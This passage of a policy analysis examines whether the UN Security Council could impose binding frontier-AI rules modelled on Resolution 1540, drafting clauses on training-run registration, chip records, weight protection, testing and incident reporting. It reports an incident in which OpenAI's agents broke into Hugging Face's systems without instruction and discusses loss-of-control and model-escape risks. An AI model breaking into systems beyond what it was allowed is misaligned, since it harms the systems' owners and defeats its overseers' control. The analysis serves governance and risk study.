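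The Security Council made its boldest finding of a threat to peace during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In August 2014 the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone asked the UN for help. Within a month, on September 18, when the virus had killed some 2,500 people, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2177, which determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. No army or armed group had caused the threat, so the resolution shows that the Council can apply Article 39 to a danger that nobody intends.

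The Ebola resolution is a weaker precedent for binding rules. The Council did not say that it was acting under Chapter VII, and the resolution mostly called on states to take steps such as lifting travel bans and sending medical staff. The outbreak was also concentrated in three countries, whose governments had asked for the Council's attention. Two of them had recently come through civil wars, so Council members could see how an epidemic might bring the fighting back.

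Six years later the Council was more cautious about a disease that killed far more people. Resolution 2532, on COVID-19, called the pandemic "likely to endanger" international peace and security. That wording comes from Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and falls short of a finding under Article 39. The number of deaths therefore did not decide the Council's wording.

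Climate change is the less favourable precedent. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft by Ireland and Niger on the security effects of climate change. The draft would have had the UN take climate risks into account in its work on preventing conflict, without limiting emissions or placing general duties on states. Its opponents argued that climate policy belonged in the UN climate treaties, where all states take part, and that the Council had neither the mandate nor the expertise.

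The Council could still adopt a text like the vetoed climate draft, because a veto is not a legal ruling. But the objections to that draft apply almost unchanged to AI. The danger is worldwide, experts disagree about its size and timing, and other UN bodies with universal membership are already working on it. In 2025 Russia questioned how AI, as a broad theme, relates to the Council's mandate. The best reply is that frontier AI, unlike climate change, has no binding treaties, but this will not persuade a government that wants neither a treaty nor a resolution.

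The Ebola and climate cases together suggest that a finding on AI needs an event or an actor that members can point to. A finding on artificial intelligence in general would probably fail, and one on frontier AI might too.

### Three ways AI could count as a threat

The Council has never said when AI would meet the test in Article 39. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a September 2026 paper from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, calls this question underdeveloped, lists it among five practical gaps and recommends that members clarify it.

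The center traces the problem to the Council's design. The Council's founders expected it to deal with identifiable actors, attributable conduct, and threats that members would recognise. AI often involves private companies, software whose workings outsiders cannot easily observe, and disputes about who is responsible. The center argues that members have no shared account of how the Council's power to act would apply, but it does not argue that the Council lacks that power. It is writing mainly about AI in conflict, not the training of frontier models.

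AI that helps people make biological weapons is the easiest case, because the Council has already called the spread of these weapons a threat to the peace, most prominently in Resolution 1540. Security Council Report notes that states have warned that AI could lower the cost and expertise needed to develop them. A drafter could present AI as a new route to a threat that the Council recognised in 1992, without asking members to accept a new kind of threat.

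Resolution 1540 already requires laws against helping non-State actors to get these weapons, so a government could object that it covers the problem. But those laws are aimed at accomplices, and a company that releases a general-purpose model without checking what information about pathogens it can provide is not obviously anyone's accomplice. A more serious objection is that the rule is premature, because researchers still disagree about how much AI adds to what a determined person could learn from books and the internet. Even so, that disagreement is only about how much AI increases the danger, and governments already agree that the weapons themselves are dangerous.

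The only danger that has clearly happened is AI agents breaking into other people's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without being told to, which is better evidence than any forecast that developers can lose control of what their systems do.

The intrusion is weaker evidence of a threat to *international peace*. The victim was a company, the damage was limited, and the intrusion ended within days. Both firms have their headquarters in the United States, where police and courts can handle the matter. The evidence would be stronger if agents had shut down hospitals in another country, or if a government had mistaken them for a foreign attack and retaliated. Security Council Report describes how hard it already is to find out who is behind a cyber operation, and an operation that nobody ordered would be even harder to explain to the state it harmed. The resulting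 risk of a crisis between states is the strongest link to Article 39, but it is so far hypothetical.

The incident may still help in negotiations by giving ambassadors a concrete example, as the *BBC China* did in 2004, even though the resolution's legal basis lies elsewhere.

A lasting loss of control over frontier AI could do more harm than anything the Council has dealt with. Security Council Report notes that UN advisory bodies have raised the possibility of systems that no one can contain and whose acts no one can trace to a person, company or state. But Article 39 requires the Council to determine the "existence" of a threat, and a skeptic would say that this rules out a future threat that some experts expect.

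Every threat concerns harm that has not happened yet. No terrorist had a nuclear weapon in 2004, but the Council adopted Resolution 1540 despite Pakistan's objection that the threat was not imminent. Security Council Report argues for acting early because the dangers of a new technology may only become clear after wide use, when they are harder to contain. If Article 39 required visible harm, the Council would have to wait until action was less likely to work.

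That is a good argument for reading Article 39 broadly, but the Council agreed on the facts in 2004 and does not now. Everyone accepted then that a nuclear bomb would kill large numbers of people, and terrorists had already used nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The permanent members do not agree that a loss of control is likely, or even that it would justify new international rules. Loss of control is therefore the hardest of the three cases to call a present threat, though it is the one that worries many AI researchers most.

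### Five states writing law for 193

Even if a resolution on AI were lawful, it could be unfair, and many governments would say so. With a treaty, a state can negotiate, refuse to sign, or sign and let its parliament vote the treaty down. A legislative resolution removes all three choices. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, but the president can have the ambassador vote for a Council resolution without asking the Senate.

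Each permanent member can veto any text that would burden it, and can also veto repeal. A resolution with no end date therefore stays in force as long as one permanent member wants to keep it, even if the other 192 UN member states want it repealed. No court can routinely review the resolution. IILJ says that the ultimate checks on the Council are political, such as criticism in the General Assembly or a refusal to comply.

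The complaint is stronger for AI because many of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Governments elsewhere might suspect that safety rules were meant to protect that lead, much as India was suspicious of export controls in 2004. A resolution that mainly restricted who could buy chips would justify the suspicion. Rules on training frontier models and securing their weights would instead put most of the work on the countries that host those models.

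Defenders of the method answer that states consented when they joined the UN, because Article 25 commits members to carry out the Council's decisions. This is legally correct, but few governments that joined before 2001 can have expected general legislation from the Council. Defenders also reply that the permanent members need the votes of at least four elected members to pass a resolution. States also write the national laws themselves, as Resolution 1540 allows, although their parliaments can decide only how to comply.

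Opinio Juris' *Legislator of Last Resort* (2007) accepts that the Council has more legitimacy when it enforces law than when it makes it, but still considers the spread of weapons of mass destruction a suitable subject for general legislation. Hou (2023) defends Council legislation more broadly, and proposes criteria for its procedure and content and ways to hold the five permanent members accountable.

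Unfairness also causes practical problems. Chesterman (2004), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, weighs the Council's legitimacy against its effectiveness and warns that states can ignore a Council that overreaches. Wood and Sthoeger, who have no doubt that the Council has the legal power to legislate, share this worry. If states come to see the Council as a routine world legislator, they may stop complying with its other decisions, including sanctions.

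One general rule has already lapsed for lack of support. In July 2002, under pressure from Washington, the Council adopted Resolution 1422, which asked the International Criminal Court to defer for a year any cases against peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the court. Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa protested in a joint letter. The Council renewed the arrangement once, but in 2004 the United States withdrew its request for a second renewal because it lacked the votes.

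Resolution 1422 could lapse because it had a time limit. A time limit would also answer part of the objection to an AI resolution. If the duties expired after three or five years unless the Council voted to renew them, no permanent member could keep them in force alone, and the sponsors would have to persuade nine members again. The other obvious step is to ask the General Assembly for its support. In *Tadić*, the defendant argued that only a treaty or a Charter amendment could have created the tribunal. In reply, the judges noted that the Assembly had elected the tribunal's judges, approved its budget and praised its work, though they did not treat this as a legal requirement.

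## Writing duties on frontier AI and compute

Once the Council has a legal basis, a resolution on frontier AI must specify what it requires all States to do. In 2004, the drafters of Resolution 1540 could rely on weapons treaties for their definitions, but no treaty defines a forbidden AI model. A frontier model is a lawful commercial product, and the same model can help a chemist make a medicine or a poison.

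The ban on private weapons in paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 therefore has only a limited counterpart in AI. Most of the useful text for an AI resolution would come from paragraph 3, whose controls also apply to people who hold dangerous materials lawfully.

| Duty in Resolution 1540 | Counterpart for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Prohibit private weapons | Prohibit the use of AI to make them |
| Account for materials | Register large training runs and record large chip clusters |
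| Secure materials and protect them physically | Protect model weights |
| Control exports and check end users | Control chip exports and make cloud providers check customers |
| Report on national laws | Report on national laws, and on incidents too |
| No equivalent | Test models for dangerous capabilities |

The duties would bind 193 states, but the United States and China would have to do most of the work at first. When Resolution 1540 passed in 2004, the United States already had most of the controls it wanted others to adopt. Voting for an AI resolution would commit it to regulating its own companies more strictly than Congress has.

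### What the resolution could forbid

The easiest prohibition keeps the weapons of 2004 and adds AI as a way of making them:

> *Decides* that all States shall prohibit any non-State actor from using an AI model to design, make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and shall prohibit anyone from knowingly supplying a model for that purpose.

Resolution 1540 already covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons however people make them, so a duty covering weapons made with AI would add little. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, nevertheless argues for extending the resolution to AI explicitly. Punzi notes that an autonomous AI system already counts as a "means of delivery" if it is designed to deliver these weapons, but a chatbot does not. Punzi also thinks that dual-use technology falls outside the resolution. That seems too strong, since the "related materials" defined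 in the resolution's footnote include dual-use technology on a control list.

A government could bring model weights under Resolution 1540 by putting them on its own control list. In January 2025 the United States added the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to its export controls, but in May, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule. The resolution's 2004 footnote doesn't specify whose list counts, so one country's listing may bind only that country.

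A ban on dangerous models in general would need a definition of danger. The best available wording is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a state law on frontier developers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York uses the same definition, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

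In California the definition determines what companies plan for and report on. It would be a poor basis for a criminal offence because it depends on a forecast. Honest experts could disagree about whether a model met it, and people should not be imprisoned over such a disagreement.

### Four tests of "non-State actor"

Resolution 1540 (2004) defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state, regardless of motive. As Datan points out, the resolution does not rely on any definition of "terrorist".

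A terrorist cell is a non-State actor, but it is very unlikely to train a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips running for months. It would instead download a published model, steal one, or pay for a subscription. A clause that only barred non-State actors from "developing" frontier AI would cover none of these routes.

A licensed frontier company acts under state authority, so the ban would not apply to it. It is less clear whether the ban would cover companies in countries without licensing. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, includes a clause that its section on frontier models may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing. An American developer therefore breaks no federal licensing law when it trains a model, but no official has authorised the training either. If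 a company acts under state authority whenever the state permits what it does, the ban covers no law-abiding company. If state authority requires explicit authorisation, every American frontier developer is a non-State actor until Washington sets up a licensing system.

A voluntary accord would not settle the matter, because it would not grant legal authority. In September 2026 Trump signed one with the heads of leading AI companies and described it as "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

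Neither reading helps with loss of control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company was entitled to run its test, and nobody there had decided to break in. An AI agent is probably not an "individual or entity" in the sense of the footnote, so no non-State actor carried out the intrusion.

A state laboratory is outside the definition, for the same reason that official arsenals are. But thieves can steal its weights and its agents can escape, just as at a company. Only duties on whoever holds a model would cover a state laboratory, and governments may resist even those for military work. California's definition of catastrophic risk similarly excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A company that trains a model under a defence contract could probably claim the same exemption.

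The most awkward case is a volunteer group that releases open weights, meaning weights that anyone may download. If its members live in six countries and publishing is legal in all of them, the group is in the same position as the unlicensed company. A ban on publication above some threshold would put the group in the same legal category as the terrorist cell, for something that universities do routinely. The definition also has a loophole, because it refers to the authority of *any* state, so one government could take the group outside the ban everywhere by approving the release.

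A drafter could avoid most of this by using "non-State actor" only for the crimes. The other duties could cover "any person or body, public or private, that develops, stores or supplies a covered model". Defence ministries would probably object to the word "public", since it could bring them under these duties.

### Registering training runs and recording chips

States account for plutonium by weighing it. In AI the nearest things to count are training runs and chips. For the first, a clause might read:

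> *Decides* that all States shall require anyone in their territory who plans to train an AI model using more than [threshold] operations to register the training run with a national authority before it begins, giving the developer's name, the location of the chips and the expected number of operations.

The European Union already has a similar rule. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets, or is expected to meet, the threshold for the strictest duties. The rule applies even at the planning stage, because companies allocate compute for large runs well in advance, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. Illinois will require frontier developers to register with state regulators, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

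Licensing goes further than registration by letting the government refuse a training run as well as know about it in advance. In early December 2026 the US Congress was considering three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, including Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before any release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, despite the wording of the June order. None of the bills is law. China comes closer to licensing, since providers of public chatbots there have had to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator since 2023. But offering the service to the public triggers the duty, whatever the size of the training run.

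A second clause would deal with chips:

> *Decides* that all States shall keep a record of every site in their territory whose AI chips can together perform more than 10¹⁹ operations per second, including its owner, its operator and any large transfer of chips to or from it.

That figure corresponds to about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that many developers have used for training since 2022. Chips are easier to inventory than models because they are physical objects with serial numbers. But the chips used to train a frontier model can also be used to run models that answer customers' questions or to forecast the weather, so an inventory would show a site's computing capacity but not how the site was using it.

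### Protecting model weights

> *Decides* that all States shall require anyone who stores the weights of a covered model to protect them against theft, copying and tampering by outsiders or staff, and to report any suspected loss at once.

Nuclear material accounting and security support each other because a stolen kilogram leaves the stock a kilogram short. An inventory of model weights would not reveal theft by copying, because the original stays in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

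Existing rules require little security for model weights. California's law, for example, makes large developers describe and follow cybersecurity practices for protecting their unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum standard. A Council text could borrow the phrase "appropriate effective measures" from Resolution 1540. States would easily agree on that wording but would find it hard to apply.

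Published weights are a bigger problem, because nobody can protect a file that anyone may download. If the clause exempts them, a developer can escape the duty by publishing the model. If it covers them, it restricts publication and needs explicit wording to be upheld in a European court.

People who modify a model after it is published are also hard to regulate. Under EU guidelines, someone who trains an existing model further takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. This sensibly exempts small businesses, but it also exempts nearly everyone who strips out a model's safeguards, since that takes a tiny fraction of the original compute.

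### Chip exports and cloud customers

Paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 already contains most of the language needed to control chip exports. A drafter could add advanced AI chips to the goods it covers and copy the preamble's assurance that controls should not hamper peaceful cooperation. India and other importers would read that assurance closely.

Export rules miss the customer who never imports a chip and rents time on one abroad. The counterpart to end-user controls is therefore a duty on cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing:

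> *Decides* that all States shall require anyone who rents out compute to verify the identity of a customer, and of any person for whom the customer acts, before supplying more than 10²⁴ operations in a month.

At ordinary efficiency that limit equals about 960 H100s running continuously for thirty days, so it would not affect a university department or a normal business. The provider would know who was paying and how much compute they used, but usually not what they were computing. Banks make similar checks on large payments, and people evade them in similar ways. A customer could split an order among three providers in three countries, each of which would see only a third of it, or pass the checks by using a shell company with clean papers.

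### Testing models and reporting incidents

Resolution 1540 does not require any testing, because the danger of nerve gas was already known. But even the developer of a new AI model may not know what the model can do until someone tests it.

> *Decides* that all States shall ensure that an independent evaluator tests each covered model developed in their territory, before the developer puts it to any use, for the ability to help make weapons of mass destruction, to attack computer systems, or to evade human control.

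The words "any use" matter because a duty to test before public release would not have applied to the July break-in, which began inside OpenAI's own tests. A duty to test before any use would still have to exempt the testing itself, so a separate rule on containment would also be needed.

Testing also requires staff. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 27 countries together have 36 evaluators, most governments will have none, and the clause would have to let them rely on tests done elsewhere.

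Private auditors could fill part of the gap. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly independent audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). Six American companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Under the September accord, the auditors assess whether a company's internal controls work, which is useful but is not the same as testing a model.

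States' reports under Resolution 1540 describe laws, but for AI, reports of events would be more useful. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted five months after Chernobyl, is a better model than Resolution 1540.

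> *Decides* that all States shall notify the Committee within 72 hours of learning that an AI system has acted outside its operator's control and entered computer systems in another State, or that someone has stolen the weights of a covered model.

Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and California gives them fifteen days. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone's life is at risk. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California counts a loss of control or the theft of model weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July break-in injured nobody, so it would qualify only if the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. For this reason, the sample clause does not require injury.

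### How much compute is 10²⁶ operations?

Several of these clauses depend on a compute threshold, and the figure that American states have chosen is 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a fair estimate is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The rest is division:

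- 10²⁶ operations ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ per second = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work for one chip.
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours.
- 69 million chip-hours ÷ 2,400 hours (100 days) = about 29,000 chips.

The first version of New York's law, signed in December 2025, applied only if compute costs also exceeded $100 million, according to Mondaq's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. If 10²⁶ operations take 69 million chip-hours, they cost $100 million at about $1.44 per chip-hour. Below that price, a developer could have passed 10²⁶ operations and stayed outside the law. The final version dropped the cost test and adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

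The same arithmetic puts the current legal thresholds on one scale:

| Law | Training compute above | H100s needed for 100 days | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ | 29 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | Assess and reduce serious risks |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |

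The lowest EU figure is only a guide and applies to models that can generate text, sound, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cyberattacks and loss of human control among the serious risks in the second row. California's law is already in force, and most of the Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York's law takes effect on the same day.

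### Why a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, for example, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, or about 1,100 H100s running for 100 days. A resolution with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would then miss models as capable as those its drafters meant to cover.

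The threshold would also catch more and more models that had fallen behind the frontier. According to Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in July 2026, but analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. California has ordered a review of its definition every year from 2027. Regular updates would be much harder for the Council, since a permanent member could veto any change to a number in the resolution. A drafter could put the number in an annex and let a committee revise it, but Council committees usually work by consensus, so any of the fifteen members could block a change.

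Faster chips do not change how many operations a run takes, so they don't directly affect a threshold counted in operations. They do undermine a rule that counts chips, because a chip two and a half times as fast as the H100 would cut the 29,000 chips to about 11,600. The sample clause on chip sites therefore uses operations per second. Faster and cheaper chips also let more developers reach the threshold, including some in countries that never expected to have such a developer.

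Developers can also split a run across several sites. Ten sites with 2,900 H100s each could do the same work in the same 100 days, if the connections between them were good enough. None would appear in a record of sites with 10,000 chips or more. If the sites were in ten countries, each government might see a run of 10²⁵ operations and conclude that it had nothing to register. The registration clause should therefore count all the compute that goes into one model, wherever the chips are, and require the developer to declare the total.

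The hardest gap to close is the compute used to run a model after training. A developer can let a finished model work on a problem for longer, or run thousands of copies together, and get results that would otherwise need a larger model. California's compute count includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but not the compute used to run the model. New York uses the same definition.

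Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, can also keep a model below the threshold. New York's first version covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, compared with $100 million for the original models. The final version uses California's definition, which has no such rule.

### Compute, capability or use

Compute is one possible trigger for the duties. They could also apply to models that can do certain dangerous things, or to people who use any model in certain ways.

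| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Very large training runs, before they begin | Efficient, distilled and modified models; heavy use of compute at run time |
| Capability | Dangerous models, however anyone trained them | Abilities that testers fail to find; the training run itself |
| Use | People who do harm with any model | Loss of control; careless developers who intend no harm |

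California's law sets sensible criteria for choosing a definition. Reviewers must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold meets the first two criteria well and the third reasonably well, which explains much of its popularity. Its weakness is that it measures the effort put into training rather than the danger the Council would be worried about.

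The Trump administration's June order selects models by capability and sets no compute threshold. It tells the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" with the help of a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. A classified American test could hardly trigger a UN duty, because China and Russia would have to accept results they could not see. If the test were open, developers could train their models to look harmless on it.

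A use trigger is closest to paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 and the easiest to put into criminal law. The same June order directs the US attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But under a text based only on use, prosecutors would have had nobody to charge for the Hugging Face intrusion, and such a text would do nothing to protect model weights.

The EU combines the first two triggers. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but a developer can contest this with evidence about what the model can do, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk. This is probably the best design for a resolution too. Developers would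 have to register based on compute and take on further duties based on test results. But it would be difficult to find a body to do the Commission's job. If national authorities did it, the US government would judge American models and the Chinese government would judge Chinese ones.

For a country with no frontier developer and, say, two modest data centres, the choice of trigger would affect how much work the resolution creates. Under a compute trigger, it would pass a short law, check the two sites occasionally and report that nobody had exceeded the threshold. If the resolution included the clause on rented compute, its data centres would also have to identify any very large customers. A capability trigger tied to where a model is developed would require about as little. If the trigger covered every model on sale in the country, the government would need evaluators it does not have, or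 would have to trust foreign results. A use trigger would create the most work for its police and courts, which would have to investigate crimes committed with models built in other countries. To gain that government's support, drafters could let states without covered developers or large data centres meet the registration and testing duties with a one-page declaration, renewed each year.

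## What the Council has done on AI since 2023

On the public record, no member has proposed clauses like these to the Council. The Council's work on AI since 2023 has consisted almost entirely of meetings, which are easy to arrange. The presidency rotates monthly among the members in alphabetical order, and the president can hold a "signature event" on a subject of its choice, chaired by a minister and briefed by outside experts.

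| Date | Convener | Subject | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 18, 2023 | United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks of AI | None |
| October 21, 2024 | Switzerland | Scientific developments, especially neurotechnology | Presidential statement, without the word AI |
| December 19, 2024 | United States | AI | None |
| April 2025 | Greece, with France and South Korea | Safe and trustworthy AI (informal meeting) | None |
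| September 24, 2025 | South Korea | AI and international peace and security | None |
| December 31, 2025 | Four members | AI in the Council | Joint statement in their own names |
| September 23, 2026 | France | Safety risks of frontier AI | None reported |
| November 24, 2026 | Held under Latvia's presidency | Resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change | None reported |

### The British meeting of July 2023

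Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the first meeting as a signature event of the British presidency. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, chaired it. The briefers were Guterres, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Guterres made the most ambitious proposal. In the UN Security Council's official record, *9381st meeting* (2023), he welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and named three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for flying; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. He did not choose between them, although a body that inspects companies would be far harder to agree on than one that assesses research. He did want the new body to "establish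 and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance", which is more than the climate panel does.

He also explained why the nuclear model fits AI badly. Powerful models were already available to the public, private companies led the field, and AI tools "can be moved around the world while leaving very little trace". These are still the main difficulties in adapting Resolution 1540 to AI.

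Guterres asked the Council to show leadership towards common measures on transparency, accountability and oversight, but he did not ask it to legislate. He addressed his more detailed requests to member states in general, asking for national strategies for responsible AI, agreed norms for military use, a global framework for the use of AI in counter-terrorism, and a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

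Clark advised the Council to start with testing. He said that no standards or even best practices existed for testing frontier systems for misuse or safety, and that this gave companies an information advantage over governments. He expected regulation to fail if it began with "grand policy ideas" and had no measurements behind them. This concern applies to a clause that requires independent evaluation, because states could all formally comply while their evaluators tested different things.

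Zeng wanted governments to use AI to detect disinformation and misunderstandings between countries, and to defend computer networks rather than attack them. He also proposed that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security, because he thought experts would agree more easily than diplomats. The Council has not created one.

Among the elected members, Brazil thought the General Assembly was a better place for a long discussion because every state has a seat there. Mozambique said states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor the use of AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. Mozambique thus proposed a condition for binding rules three years before the Hugging Face break-in, but the rules would have come from a treaty, not a Council order. The meeting ended without a text.

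### What members cut from the 2024 statement

The closest the whole Council has come to an agreed text on AI is a presidential statement on science. Switzerland proposed it for a meeting on October 21, 2024, which its foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, was to chair. The Swiss focused on neurotechnology, such as brain-computer implants. They invited two neuroscientists from Lausanne, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, and the president of the governing council of a Geneva centre on the governance of security forces. The discussion also covered quantum technology and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks (United Nations, 2024).

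Security Council Report's *Briefing on "Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments"* (2024) describes the negotiations. Switzerland circulated a draft on October 4 and later put a version under the silence procedure, in which a text becomes final unless a member objects by a deadline. Members objected three times before a revised version passed on October 21.

They made several changes along the way:

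- The first draft invited the Secretary-General to brief the Council every year on scientific advances, and to consider them in conflict prevention and in planning UN missions. One member had the paragraph removed.
- Early drafts referred to humanitarian law, human rights law, and the responsible and ethical use of technology. These also went at the request of one member, and only a general reference to international law and the UN Charter survived.
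- Several members asked for more on closing scientific divides between countries, including through voluntary transfers of technology.
- One member wanted the text to acknowledge the General Assembly's work on science.

The UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024) commits Council members to considering scientific advances more systematically, "where appropriate, and in line with its mandate". The statement does not contain the word AI, but two months later the Swiss representative cited it as a result of Switzerland's work on technologies such as AI.

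The deleted briefing would have taken each government perhaps a morning a year. If one member would not accept that, a duty to register training runs seems a very long way off. But the comparison is imperfect, because Security Council Report does not identify the member that objected, and an elected member acting alone could not have blocked the same paragraph in a resolution.

### The American meeting of December 2024

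Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, chaired the next meeting on December 19, 2024. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it as a signature event of the US presidency of the Council. Guterres spoke again, joined by the computer scientists Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University.

LeCun made the clearest case to the Council against new restrictions. The UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024) records his view that current AI posed no existential risk and was not much more dangerous than search engines and textbooks. He expected AI to surpass human abilities eventually, probably over the next decade or two, but to remain under human control because of built-in guardrails. He wanted governments to align their rules so as not to hinder open-source models, whose weights anyone may download.

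LeCun's claim that AI systems could not really reason or plan has held up poorly, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face nineteen months later. His argument about open models does not depend on that claim. He thought many governments would refuse to let a handful of companies control what their citizens read and learn from, and a ban on publishing weights would give those companies more control.

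Li wanted governments to invest in AI as well as regulate it. She proposed a multilateral research institute that would pool money and experts across countries and set norms for developing AI. She also said nobody yet understood the scale of risks such as disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems, and asked for a global research agenda to find out.

Guterres urged states to set up the scientific panel and the global dialogue they had agreed on that September, and repeated his 2026 deadline for rules on autonomous weapons. Blinken hoped the Council would help to set and "eventually enforce" norms on AI, while Russia called it the wrong forum.

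Three elected members asked for binding rules:

- Ecuador wanted a legally binding framework for lethal autonomous weapons.
- Mozambique wanted binding standards for the use of AI in armed conflict, which would also prevent its misuse to destabilise regions or undermine states' sovereignty.
- Algeria wanted a binding framework against unlawful military uses of AI. Its ambassador, Amar Bendjama, pointed to the UN's new draft treaty on cybercrime, negotiated under an Algerian chair, as evidence that states could still agree on such things.

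All three were thinking mainly of war, and none of them asked the Council to write the rules itself. Ecuador's foreign minister raised the idea of an international regulator for the physical components of AI, presumably chips and other hardware, and hoped that rivalry between states would not prevent it. She gave no details, but this was the closest any Council member came at that meeting to proposing international control of hardware.

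South Korea's ambassador said that threats to peace could come from people abusing AI and also from AI "being out of human control". Most other elected members wanted the Council to support work going on elsewhere. Slovenia described the Council's role as complementary to the General Assembly's and wanted members to deal with AI within existing Council mandates. Malta looked to the expert group in Geneva that has been discussing autonomous weapons for years. Switzerland said that the countries leading AI development sit on the Council and therefore have a special responsibility.

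### Developing countries and access to AI

Many elected members considered being left without AI at least as serious a danger as its misuse. Bendjama told the Council in December 2024 that the growing divide was "about sovereignty itself". Guyana and Sierra Leone supported a UN advisory body's recommendation, made three months earlier, for a global fund to help poorer countries adopt AI. Sierra Leone added that countries needed local experts, regulators and legal institutions as well as technology transfers.

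In April 2025, Greece, France and South Korea hosted an Arria-formula meeting on AI, an informal gathering that members can hold without producing a formal record or decision. South Korea then held an open debate on September 24, chaired by its president, Lee Jae Myung, in which countries without a Council seat could also speak.

Yejin Choi, a Stanford computer scientist, focused mainly on access in her briefing. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a transcript of the opening, she argues for smaller models that need less data and computing power, and for shared computing resources for countries that have none. Bengio warned mainly of the concentration of power, malicious use and the loss of human control. He also said that states would need technology to verify any agreement, because they may not trust each other.

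Guterres asked that AI never make it easier to acquire or use prohibited weapons, a request close to the purpose of Resolution 1540. He also asked for human control over the use of force, protection against AI-generated deception, and money and computing power for poorer countries.

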